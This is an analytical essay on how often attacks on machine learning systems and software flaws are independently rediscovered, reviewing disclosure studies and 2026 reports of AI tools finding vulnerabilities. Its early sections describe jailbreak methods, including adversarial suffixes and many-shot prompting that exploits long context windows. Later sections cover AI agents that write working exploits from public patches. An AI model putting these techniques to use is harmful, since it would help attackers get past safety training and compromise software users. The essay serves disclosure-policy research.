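# How often attacks on machine learning systems are independently rediscovered, and what that implies for publication

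## What counts as finding the same attack twice

An attack on a machine learning system is a method that makes the system misbehave or leak information against its owner's wishes. Researchers who publish an attack often defend the decision by predicting that other people would have found it anyway. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) did so in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced an automated method for getting chatbots to answer requests they should refuse. They wrote that their techniques were straightforward to implement, had already appeared in similar forms, and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team" that wanted harmful content from a language model. They shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing the method in full.

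Less than a year later, the AI company Anthropic reasoned the same way about an attack on its own product. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), its researchers thought it likely that their very simple attack "could soon independently be discovered", if it had not been already. Both groups also had other reasons to publish. Zou and colleagues pointed out that hand-written tricks with a similar effect were already circulating widely, and Anthropic wanted other developers to help find a fix. The prediction they share is the core of the inevitable-rediscovery argument that publishing an attack does little harm because others would soon have found it anyway.

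In *Taking Stock*, a study of repeat finds in browsers, phones and other software, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) think it reasonable to assume that people will find any flaw more than once over a long enough period. The same is presumably true of attacks on models. If so, Zou and colleagues' word "ultimately" applies to almost every attack and doesn't help anyone decide whether to publish a particular one this month. Someone could check Anthropic's "soon", though, given dates and an agreed way of deciding when two groups have found the same attack.

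Both attacks are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safety training or filters should refuse. A prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but obeys as an instruction, overriding what the developer or user asked for. A web page that makes a summarizing assistant end every summary with a poem about cheese would be a prompt injection, even though no safety rule forbids such poems. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. Under Willison's test, which the blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is a prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. The distinction affects counting because two people can write inputs that share most of their words and still find different flaws,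 one in a model's safety training and the other in an application built around the model.

Academic teams usually announce an attack in a preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review, most often on arXiv. Many also practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected vendor first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The custom comes from software security. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) recounts how people tired of waiting for vendors in the 1990s began posting flaws on open mailing lists, sometimes with instructions for exploiting them. Deadlines were a compromise between the two sides, and CERT/CC, a center that mediates between finders and vendors, gave vendors forty-five days. The period between the private report and publication, when finder and vendor keep the flaw secret, is called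 the embargo. Ozment observes that both sides assumed rediscovery was likely, but treated it as a reason to get flaws fixed before an attacker found them too.

### Instance, technique and class

Suppose a children's game uses a trained filter to keep the word "broccoli" out of its chat, and in one month six players who don't know each other get past it. Two type "br0ccoli", with a zero, and one types "brocc0li". Another puts spaces between the letters, a fifth uses hyphens, and the sixth writes "little green trees". How many of these attacks were found twice depends on what has to match for two attacks to count as the same.

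| Level | What has to match | Distinct attacks | With a second finder | Rediscovery rate for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | The exact input | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Technique | The method: swapping in a digit, separating the letters, or describing the thing | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Class | The underlying weakness: the filter recognizes spellings, not meanings | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The rediscovery rate is the share of known attacks that someone else finds independently within a stated period, and here it goes from 20% to 100% without any change in what the players did. Two finds that match as instances also match as techniques and as classes, but not the other way round. A coarser level can therefore only add to the number of people who found what a given player found. (The percentage itself can dip on the way up, if the merging joins attacks that already had several finders. A player's chance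 of having company never falls.)

In ordinary software, the flaw is a fairly natural unit for counting rediscoveries. It sits in particular lines of code, and a patch that fixes it for one finder generally fixes it for the next. Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw still takes judgment. Herr and colleagues count as a rediscovery either the original flaw or a "closely related flaw deemed similar enough to be functionally identical". Ozment warns that a vendor may have combined two reasonably different flaws into one record. When Herr and colleagues checked the records of Google's Chrome browser by hand, they rejected both of the duplicates listed for one bug, because one concerned unrelated software and nobody could reproduce the other.

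For attacks on models, whether the same fix stops both is a poor test of sameness, because a defense can block many instances of a technique without stopping the technique itself. Zou and colleagues expected some of their exact strings to stop working once the companies knew about them, but could not say how anyone would address the underlying problem, or whether anyone could. Anthropic tested a defense against its own attack, which fills a prompt with a great many sample dialogues. Training a model to refuse such prompts only raised the number of dialogues needed to get harmful answers.

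Zou and colleagues wrote about "techniques", so it is fair to judge their sentence at the level of technique. That wording also limits how much support they can draw from the "similar forms" in earlier papers. An earlier attack that belongs only to the same class is weak evidence that a second team would soon have had the working method, and they themselves asked why earlier attempts had done worse with much the same components.

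### Independence and common triggers

A find counts as a rediscovery only if the second party did not learn of the attack from the first. A leaked draft or a co-author who belongs to both teams breaks that condition. Hints are harder to rule out. Anyone can compare patched code with the old version to find where the flaw was, and a conference talk can reveal where to look even if the speaker leaves out the details. Herr and colleagues give the example of the researchers Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, whose public work in 2017 would have led most observers to conclude that Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine had more flaws. Herr and colleagues would not consider later finds by people who took that cue strictly independent.

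Many bug hunters use fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes, and two people running the same fuzzer may well find the same bug. Herr and colleagues still count that as rediscovery, since a malicious party could run the fuzzer too. They counted a bug that both Google's automated testing system and an outsider had reported, but not one that the testing system alone had reported twice. By the same logic, two teams that start from the same earlier paper are still independent, as long as neither got the new step from the other.

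Establishing after the fact that finders worked independently mostly means asking them. Ozment looked for flaws for which Microsoft had credited more than one finder, then checked the finders' public reports or wrote to them. He counted a flaw only if at least one of two finders, or two of three, said they had worked independently. These finders had some reputation at stake, but their testimony is still better evidence of independence than two names in a record. Herr and colleagues note that some bounty hunters report one bug under several aliases. In machine learning, the usual testimony is the label "concurrent work", which authors apply to another group's similar result made public at about the same time as their own.

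Coordinated disclosure also makes independent rediscovery harder to measure. Before publishing its attack, Anthropic shared it confidentially with researchers at universities and competing companies. Those researchers could no longer rediscover it independently, though they were among the people most likely to have done so.

Two independent finds can also fall close together without a leak, when an event such as a model release or a new feature makes an attack possible for many people at once. The many-shot attack depends on a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at one time. At the start of 2023 that was about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of a long essay; by April 2024 some models accepted a million or more. Anil et al. (2024) therefore call the attack "newly feasible" in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, the full paper on it. Nobody could have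 found it in a usable form on the older models, but anyone with access to a long-context model could try.

Software has similar triggers. Ozment lists the arrival of a new product, the discovery of a new class of flaw that people then look for everywhere, and a new kind of target. After attention turned to the code that graphics libraries use to process files, people published twenty-two different flaws in such libraries between August and October 2004.

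When a trigger leads several people to find the same attack at about the same time, their discoveries are still independent. A short lag, meaning the time from the first discovery to the next independent one, is therefore not in itself a sign of copying. Nor does a short lag after a trigger show that an attack without one would have been rediscovered as quickly. For attacks that a trigger made possible, the time from the trigger to the first discovery is more informative.

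### Rates, periods and a simple model

The simplest model of rediscovery assumes a constant hazard rate, written h: the chance per unit of time that an attack not yet found by anyone else is found now. Cut a period of length t into n short slices. In each slice the chance that nobody finds the attack is about 1 − ht/n, so the chance that it stays unfound through all of them is (1 − ht/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get thinner this approaches exp(−ht). The chance of at least one rediscovery within time t is therefore

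P(t) = 1 − exp(−ht)

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) reported a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year for one private stock of software flaws. Setting P(1) = 0.057 gives a hazard of h = −ln(0.943), or about 0.0587 a year. Ninety days is 0.247 of a year, so the probability of rediscovery in that time is P = 1 − exp(−0.0587 × 0.247), or about 1.4%. Over fourteen years, the same hazard gives 56%. A person could truthfully quote any of these three percentages as "the rediscovery rate", but a reader who did not know the period could not tell whether the flaws were easy or hard to find again.

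Ablon's own measurements show the same pattern in real data, with rediscovery rates of 0.87% for 90 days, 5.7% for a year and 40% for the full fourteen years. The 90-day and fourteen-year figures are both lower than the constant-hazard model predicts, though some of the gap may come from how Ablon counted. Ablon took the median over many successive intervals, and when the intervals are short, the median can easily be below the average. Over the fourteen-year span, other people had little time to find flaws that entered the stock near the end.

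Real hazard rates probably don't stay constant. People find the easy attacks first, so the rate falls as only harder ones remain. A trigger raises the rate sharply. The rate also depends on how many people are searching. If several teams work separately, their hazard rates add up. Ozment notes that models of flaw-finding need a measure of time that accounts for effort, because a hundred testers do more searching in a month than five do.

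The model is still useful for putting a number on "soon". If the hazard is constant, the average wait for the next finder is 1/h, which is about seventeen years in the software example. If "soon" means an even chance within six months, h must be about 1.39 a year, roughly twenty-four times the rate in the software example. Anyone who says that others would soon have found an attack is implicitly assuming a hazard rate of roughly that size.

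### Finders who leave no record

Data on rediscovery come from people who report what they find. A criminal group or an intelligence agency that finds a flaw has every reason to keep it secret and use it, so its find never appears as a duplicate in anyone's records. Ablon measured the overlap between one private stock of flaws and public knowledge, but describes the overlap between the private stocks of opposing sides as "a big unknown". Someone deciding whether to publish would most like to know whether the people who might misuse the attack already have it, and the data do not show this.

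Records also miss rediscoveries because researchers who come second often drop the result. Once a flaw is public, a later finder gains little by reporting it again, as Herr and colleagues point out, and Ozment adds that such a finder would have trouble showing that the discovery was independent. The usable records therefore come mainly from the embargo, before the patch appears, when a second finder does not yet know about the first. Even then, the second report may not be recorded. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project credited only one of them in its records.

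Unfinished rediscoveries probably go unrecorded more often in academic work than in bug reporting, because a paper takes longer to finish than a bug report. A doctoral student who sees their own half-built attack in a new preprint has good reason to move on to another project, and no database records the abandoned work. Papers described as "concurrent work" come from teams that had nearly finished when the other paper appeared.

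## Rediscovery rates for software flaws before AI tools

Software security researchers debated rediscovery almost twenty years before Zou and colleagues published their attack, but the reasoning was reversed. Bug hunters justified their work by arguing that criminals were likely to find the same flaws. If criminals were unlikely to find them, much of that justification disappeared. Rescorla set out to check how likely rediscovery was in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004).

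### Rescorla's argument and Ozment's count

Rescorla's model begins with a researcher who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher publishes it along with a fix, attackers read the announcement and break into machines whose owners are slow to install the fix. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case the attacker exploits it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, and when the flaw comes to light the world pays C_pub as well. With p for the probability of rediscovery, publishing reduces the expected damage only if

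p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p has to be above 50% if the secret attacks do as much damage as the public ones, and above 80% if they do a quarter as much.

Rescorla had no record of duplicate finds from which to measure p, the probability of rediscovery, so he inferred it from the overall rate at which people were finding flaws. If people find flaws in random order, p can't be higher than the share of all flaws that are ever found. If they are using up the supply, they should find flaws more slowly as a product ages. Rescorla looked for this slowdown in 1,391 flaws with usable dates from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. None of the four operating systems he examined separately showed a reliable slowdown, which would fit a supply so large that few flaws are found twice.

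Pooling all the flaws did produce a declining curve, with a time constant of 48.6 months. Rescorla thought the pooled data exaggerated the decline and used the curve as the best case for disclosure. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that someone finds a given flaw within a year is 1 − exp(−12/48.6), or about 22%. Most of the rates later researchers measured directly are lower. Even in that best case, he saw no net benefit in publishing, because harm years from now counts for less than the same harm today. His conclusion therefore didn't depend entirely on rediscovery being rare.

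Rescorla also admitted that a p of zero was "clearly unrealistic". He thought it more likely that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while many others are almost never found again. He limited his argument to the routine publication of new instances of known classes of flaw. He allowed that research into new classes "may very well be worthwhile", so the argument doesn't cover a paper that announces a new kind of attack.

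Ozment responded a year later by counting actual duplicates. In its security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws. Fourteen of these, or 7.7%, had at least two independent finders, and two of the fourteen had three. The yearly rate stayed between 6.6% and 8.5%. Ozment could date a second report for only five of the fourteen. It came within ten days of the first in two cases, after 45 days in one, and after more than a year in the other two.

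These duplicates disprove the idea that rediscovery is negligible. They don't show that p is above one half, or what p is over the life of a product, because Ozment could count only those that arrived while Microsoft was working on a patch. The patch took about three months or less for half of the fourteen flaws. Ozment also used 39 flaws in one release of the operating system OpenBSD to challenge the claim that the supply of flaws never runs down. Two standard models in which the discovery rate declines fitted the data, though Ozment's later work with more data found that the decline began later and was slower.

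### A private stock, 2002 to 2016

Rescorla and Ozment both used public records. Ablon and Andy Bogart, of the US research institute RAND, instead obtained data on a private collection of 207 exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. All of them targeted zero-day flaws, meaning flaws with no public fix. The exploits came from a group that the study calls BUSBY. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The data RAND received excluded another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive to share.

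By March 2016, outsiders had made 75 of the 207 flaws public, 69 of them through a security patch and six through a mailing list, blog or book. BUSBY had disclosed eight itself. Another 21 had disappeared from current versions because programmers rewrote the code, apparently without noticing the flaw. The public still didn't know about 79, including 13 in products that nobody maintained any more, and the status of the last 24 was uncertain.

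To get a yearly rediscovery rate, Ablon counted the flaws in the collection that others had found and made public by the end of each year, removed them from the collection, and carried the rest forward along with any flaws BUSBY had newly found. The published 5.7% is the median of the yearly percentages. The rate varied a great deal from year to year, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, which is larger than the median.

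The study also estimated that flaws became public an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY discovered them. A quarter were public within about a year and a half, and another quarter took more than nine and a half years. If the hazard is constant, an average of 6.9 years means a rate of 1/6.9, or 0.145 a year, and a 13.5% chance of becoming public within twelve months. That is more than twice the 5.7% that most people quote from the study.

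The difference probably comes from how the flaws were counted. The yearly percentages include flaws that BUSBY had found only weeks before the count, and a median gives no extra weight to the worst years. The survival estimate follows each flaw from its own discovery date, although only 127 of the exploits had good enough dates. The survival estimate is the better guide to how long a newly found flaw will stay private, and it brings RAND's result much closer to those of later studies.

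Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, welcomed the "cold hard data" in an email quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. On his blog, Hanno Böck called the data so weak that the conclusions were "almost entirely meaningless". Nobody outside the project knew who BUSBY was, how it had chosen the flaws, or whether it could veto the report. BUSBY had a commercial interest in the result, since a low rediscovery rate makes secret flaws look safer to keep, and Böck found it inexcusable that the report never discussed this. He accepted the average life as a fair description of these particular flaws. He objected mainly to the rediscovery rate, because RAND wanted to know how often an adversary finds the same flaw but had measured how often the public does.

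The company Risk Based Security, in a post now on Flashpoint's site, also complained that nobody could check a closed dataset. It doubted that RAND knew when the second finders had discovered the flaws, and not just when their finds became public. It also found a rate that ranged from under 1% to 40% hard to believe. That last complaint is weak, because any rate that accumulates over time will be small after 90 days and large after fourteen years.

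RAND had already conceded Böck's main point. Its report calls the use of public finds as a stand-in for an adversary's "a weak assumption", adopted because no other data were available. Presenting the study at the Black Hat security conference, Ablon warned on one slide that the results applied only to similar datasets and that comparing several private collections would have been better. As Böck pointed out, however, the report's summary and the press release, which are what most people read, left out the weak assumption.

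### Duplicate reports at Google and Mozilla

Herr, Schneier and Morris, at Harvard, counted duplicates in the records of software projects. In the first version of their study, from July 2017, they reported that other people independently found 15 to 20% of more than 4,300 flaws within a year. In October they replaced it with a version that covered about 2,700 flaws and gave an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%.

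| Software | Period | Serious flaws | With a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The revision was mostly a correction. Herr and colleagues had relied on the "duplicate" label in the bug database of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google's automated testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and in other cases one person had reported the same bug twice. The team rechecked the Chrome duplicates by hand, kept only those with two different finders, and restricted the sample to flaws in the stable version that ordinary users run. They filtered the Firefox records in a similar way. The rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points, while the Android figure stayed about the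 same.

Herr and colleagues found that people had rediscovered 6.9% of Chrome flaws within a month of the first report and 9.5% within three months. For Android, the figures were 13.9% and 20.2%. They explicitly disagreed with RAND's figure of under 1% for 90 days. The Chrome total barely rose after three months, but their curves flatten partly because the records capture few rediscoveries after a patch.

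### The dispute over government stockpiles

Both studies appeared during a political argument over the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the US government's internal procedure for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for spying and police work. Two days after RAND published its study, *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) argued that if the government's own flaws resembled BUSBY's, prompt disclosure would bring little benefit, and that the agencies "may be stockpiling just enough". Clary recognized that the data covered public discoveries rather than discoveries by foreign spies. The data also did not account for theft, which had recently exposed hacking tools from US agencies.

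The first Harvard version supported the opposite conclusion. Herr and colleagues combined their rate with an outside estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency held, and suggested that rediscovery of secret US government flaws could account for up to a third of all the zero-day flaws that people detect in use each year. They dropped this calculation from the October version, writing that nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws the agency keeps, so any such number "can only be an educated guess". They did mention one leak of the agency's tools, which included five serious flaws. Someone else had already found one of the five, but nobody knows what share of the agency's stock those five represent.

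Better estimates of the rediscovery rate would not have settled whether to keep flaws secret or disclose them. Ablon observes that a low rate supports keeping flaws secret if they are plentiful, because fixing one leaves attackers with many others, and also if they are hard to find. But someone who fears a catastrophe can conclude from the same low rate that any chance of rediscovery is too much.

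### Fourteen years of browser reports

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) collected the largest of these datasets for *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, with 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. They removed repeat reports by the same person and separated flaws in stable releases from flaws in the development versions that mainly testers use.

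| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws rediscovered | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Flaws in Chromium's stable releases seem to have been harder to find than flaws in its development versions. The rate in the top row is only twice as high for the stable releases, even though more than six times as many outsiders were reporting flaws in them and had almost seven times as long to do it before a patch arrived. Atefi and colleagues conclude that stable flaws were harder to find in both browsers, and they infer that testers find most of the easy flaws before a version reaches the public.

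They also dealt with the problem that had flattened the Harvard curves. For each day after the first report, they took only the flaws that were still unpatched and measured the share that someone rediscovered that day. This is close to a direct measurement of the hazard rate, which fell quickly. According to the curves they fitted, the chance of rediscovery on day 30 was about a tenth of the chance on day one for Chromium and about an eighth for Firefox.

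### Why the numbers differ

| Study | Flaws in the sample | Who counts as the second finder | When the count stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Another outsider whom Microsoft credits | Patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon | 207 in a private stock | Anyone who makes the flaw public | End of each year, or March 2016 | 5.7% a year; 40% in all |
| Herr and colleagues | About 2,700 serious flaws | Anyone else who reports it, vendor included | Patch | 12.7% |
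| Atefi and colleagues | Stable-release flaws in two browsers | Any other reporter | Usually the patch | 8.6% and 9.3% |

Part of the gap between the RAND and Harvard rediscovery rates comes from the kinds of flaws studied. BUSBY collected flaws that skilled people could turn into working exploits and that customers would pay for. Bug-bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reports, attract a much larger and more mixed crowd, who tend to find the easiest flaws. Ablon cites estimates of 300 to 3,000 top-level researchers worldwide, compared with more than 26,000 people signed up with one bounty company, Bugcrowd. Herr and colleagues obtained Bugcrowd figures that show rediscovery of 16.9% of its most severe bugs, and of 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two tiers.

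The studies also count different people as second finders. RAND counted only finds that became public. In Harvard's data, a flaw can count as rediscovered because an outsider and Google's own staff both found it. That is a real second find, but it is weak evidence of whether a criminal would have found the flaw. Atefi and colleagues identified 55 browser flaws that attackers had exploited. These differed significantly from the flaws that outside bug hunters reported, in both severity and the releases they affected. The comparison is rough because there are so few cases, but it is a reason not to treat bug hunters as stand-ins for criminals.

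Observation periods also differ. The Harvard study compared its results with RAND's yearly rate, but it stopped observing most of its flaws when they were patched, well before a year had passed. If Atefi and colleagues' 8.6% for stable Chromium reflects 81 days' exposure, a constant hazard of rediscovery would give about 34% over a full year. Nobody has observed a rate that high in Chromium, and the true figure would be a good deal lower because the hazard falls so quickly. The calculation still shows how much the rediscovery rate before a patch could differ from the rate within a year.

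Finally, measured rediscovery rates depend heavily on how a database defines a duplicate. For Chrome, over overlapping years, an earlier study that Herr and colleagues cite gave a rate of 4.6%, and slides that Herr, Ablon and colleagues prepared for a Black Hat panel gave 6.2%. Herr and colleagues' final figure was 10.8%, about three points lower than in their first version. Risk Based Security had similar trouble when it built a trial dataset from Microsoft's credits. Microsoft kept changing the format of its acknowledgements, as Flashpoint's post explains, and in one case the same researcher appeared to have sold a single flaw to two bounty programs.

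Allowing for these differences, the studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Roughly one in ten serious flaws in popular software is independently rediscovered before it is patched, and the rate for Android is about twice that.

### Easy flaws and hard flaws

An average of one in ten could mean that every flaw has a 10% chance of rediscovery, or that a few flaws are almost certain to be found again and the rest almost never are. RAND's figures offer a simple check. A constant rate of 5.7% a year would produce 56% rediscovery over the fourteen years, but the study found about 40%. This shortfall would be expected if the easy flaws are rediscovered early and the hard ones remain.

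On its own, though, the check proves little, because the collection grew over the whole period. If the flaws had arrived at an even pace, the average flaw would have been exposed for only seven years. The same 5.7% would then predict

1 − (1 − exp(−0.0587 × 14)) / (0.0587 × 14) = 32%

which is less than the observed 40%. The 40% is itself uncertain. The 75 flaws that outsiders made public are 36% of the collection, and one has to add the eight that BUSBY disclosed, or leave out the 21 that vanished in rewrites, to reach 40%.

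Flaws rediscovered more than once are better evidence that some flaws are easier to find than others. If every Chrome flaw were equally easy to find and duplicate reports arrived at random, with an average of m per flaw, the chance of at least one duplicate would be 1 − exp(−m). The observed rate of 10.8% gives m = 0.114, so only about 6% of the rediscovered flaws should have had two or more duplicates. Herr and colleagues found about 20%. For Firefox and Android, the same reasoning predicts 7% and 12%, but the actual share was around 30% for both. One flaw in the data had eleven duplicates. Some of the excess may come from flaws that took unusually long to patch, or from people reporting under several names, but the gap is probably too wide for these to explain all of it.

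The falling hazard that Atefi and colleagues measured suggests the same thing. They conclude that there is a "limited pool" of flaws that people find easily and quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. But the hazard could also fall because people search a new feature hard for a few weeks and then move on, even if all the flaws are equally difficult to find. Atefi and colleagues raise a version of this explanation, that flaws may be most likely to turn up soon after programmers introduce them. Differences between types of flaw are harder to explain by such bursts of attention. In Chromium, people rediscovered permission mistakes more often than any other common type, and the variation between types was statistically significant.

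An average rediscovery rate can mislead when some flaws are much easier to find than others. In an invented example, 20 of 100 flaws are easy, with a 50% chance of rediscovery each year, and 80 are hard, with a 1% chance. People rediscover about 10.8 of them in the first year, which happens to match Chrome's rate. If that rate continued, 80% would be rediscovered within fourteen years, but the real total would be about 30%. A flaw that nobody has rediscovered after five years is almost certainly a hard one, and its chance of rediscovery in the sixth year is about 1.4%.

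So the time since a flaw was found gives some indication of whether it will be rediscovered, but that doesn't help someone who has just found one. They would have to judge from the flaw itself whether it was easy to find. Ablon tested whether the type of flaw, the platform, the kind of exploit or the availability of the source code predicted how long a flaw would stay private, and found no significant effect, possibly because the sample was too small. Atefi and colleagues, who had thousands of reports, did find differences between types, but even among the most frequently rediscovered types, most flaws had no second finder.

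## Duplicate findings when AI tools search for flaws, 2026

The most recent flaws in those studies date from 2022, when bug hunters had fuzzers but no AI model that could read a program and find its flaws unaided. By early 2026 many people were using such models, and the maintainers of popular software were receiving reports of the same flaw from several of these users.

### Reports to Linux and curl

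In a message that Willison (2026) republished in April, Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, described how their number had grown. About two years earlier, the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week. That rose to around ten a week because of worthless AI-written reports. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. It was also getting duplicates every day, which Tarreau called "something that never happened before". The duplicates came from people whose tools differed, though perhaps only slightly.

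One duplicate a day among five to ten reports would mean that 10 to 20% of reports repeat another. The true share may be higher, since Tarreau didn't say how many duplicates arrived each day. Chrome and Android had comparable rates before AI tools existed, so the rate may not be new, even though it was a dramatic change for the kernel.

The increase in reports could by itself explain the increase in duplicates. If reports are spread at random over a fixed pool of flaws, the number of matching pairs grows with the square of the number of reports. Kernel reports rose about twentyfold, from two or three a week to around fifty, so matches should have become about 400 times as common. One duplicate a day in 2026 would then mean roughly one a year at the old volume, few enough that a maintainer could easily remember there being none.

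*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites research on a precedent from before AI tools. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many more people began hunting for bounties, and the number of valid duplicate reports rose disproportionately.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, saw a similar surge in reports. The project ended its bug bounty on February 1, 2026, because of junk reports. In March it began taking reports through the bounty platform HackerOne again, and they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of real vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%. By late May, according to a Stenberg post quoted by Willison (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If 15% are real, one report a day comes to about 55 real flaws a year, close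 to Stenberg's forecast of nearly 50.

Stenberg also noticed "very detailed duplicates" that matched more closely than he thought human-written reports could. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he attributes the duplicates to several people running the same tools.

Anthropic uses its own models to search other people's software for flaws and reports what they find. In November it wrote that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improved, but its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives no figure for the rate.

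Neither Tarreau nor Stenberg gives the share of flaws that had a second finder, so their accounts can't be compared directly with RAND's 5.7% a year or Harvard's 12.7%. The most thorough review of the evidence, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), doesn't give this share either. It surveyed AI vulnerability research in November, drawing on more than 50,000 sources. Its figures from the dashboards of Anthropic and other disclosure programs cover reports and fixes, not duplicates. It cites RAND's 2017 estimate for how often people rediscover privately held flaws.

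### Searchers who use the same models

Even an exact count of duplicates would be harder to interpret than it was in 2017. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an AI model reliably finds ten of them but never the other 90. Twenty people run the model and send in 200 reports. Each of the ten flaws has twenty finders, so the rediscovery rate is 100%. Someone who uses a different method and finds ten of the 100 flaws at random still has only a 10% chance of finding any particular one.

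The twenty people in this example are correlated searchers: when one finds a flaw, the others probably will too, because they share the same strengths and weaknesses. The simple model of rediscovery does not apply here because it adds up the hazard rates of separate teams. A twenty-first person running the same AI model would find the same ten flaws again without raising the chance of finding the other 90.

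*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much the flaws found by different models overlap. It tested how well five AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could attack 13 Android apps. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.ai. Each agent attempted every task twice, with two hours per attempt. Together the agents found 19 distinct flaws, with individual totals of 14, 13, 10, 9 and 6. All five agents found the same four flaws, and three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful attempts.

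If each agent had drawn its finds at random from the 19, the expected number of flaws common to all five would be

19 × (14/19) × (13/19) × (10/19) × (9/19) × (6/19) ≈ 0.75

The actual number was more than five times that, so using models from different companies was not enough to make the searchers independent. Correlation may not be the whole explanation, because some of the shared flaws may be easy for anyone to find, human or machine. When the agents had only the packaged app and not its source code, three of the five each found a flaw that the other four missed.

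How much the correlation matters depends on who the attackers are. The number of duplicates from users of one model greatly exaggerates the risk that an attacker with an unusual method will rediscover a flaw, but it is the right measure for an attacker who runs the same model. Stenberg thought that criminals could easily find as many problems as the bug hunters, "by just using the same tools", before maintainers had time to fix them.

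Attackers can't always get the same tools immediately. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its skill at finding flaws. Four months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In Anthropic's comparison, which Lbath and colleagues report, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched closed models' scores about eight months later. So if only a restricted model can find a flaw, few others may find it at first, but many may find it once a comparable model is free to download.

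PHP2Shell, a pair of serious flaws in PHP, looks like a case in which better tools led different people to the same flaws. PHP is the language behind roughly seven in ten websites, and the flaws affect every version since 2012. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* (2026), the engineer Mihail Kirov recalls auditing PHP's core in 2024. Kirov reported two problems in the same part of the code, one of which was recorded as only a crash.

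In 2026 three teams each built a working attack from a flaw that had been in PHP for about fourteen years. The security firms Calif and Wiz reported it on August 11 and August 24. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), OpenAI reported the same root cause on September 18. Calif was working under an OpenAI program, so the safer pair to treat as independent is Calif and Wiz, whose reports came 13 days apart. Kirov's explanation is that the code had stayed the same while the cost of examining it had fallen.

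### Finding a flaw from a hint

A fourth group found the PHP flaws after a hint, so its find doesn't count as rediscovery. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software company Chainguard, told The Register that one of the researchers had mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. Lorenc's team found the same bugs that night with a leading AI model. Moussouris, who has worked on disclosures involving many companies since 2008, says a hint "is a disclosure in skilled hands".

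A searcher can learn which program to examine even from a hint this vague. Suppose there are 1,000 programs worth checking, and an agent finds the flaw in one run out of 50 when pointed at the right one. A searcher who has heard the rumor will need about 50 runs to find the flaw, while one who spreads runs evenly across all the programs will need about 50,000.

A patch is a much better clue to a flaw than a rumor is, and agents can now do much of the work of tracing the patch back to the flaw. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview started from public patches and wrote attacks on browser engines within hours. GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each release came out.

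In the spring of 2026, Hyunwoo Kim and Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same Linux kernel flaw nine hours apart. Kim, who reported it first, posted a fix publicly but explained its importance for security only to a closed list of engineers. Somebody else noticed the fix, worked out what it was for and announced it, which ended the embargo.

A vendor's records don't usually show whether the second person to report a flaw had heard a rumor about it, so discoveries that began with a hint can inflate the rediscovery rate. Ozment's method of asking the finders is hardly practical for a project that gets several reports a day. Some of the duplicates that maintainers now see may result from leaks.

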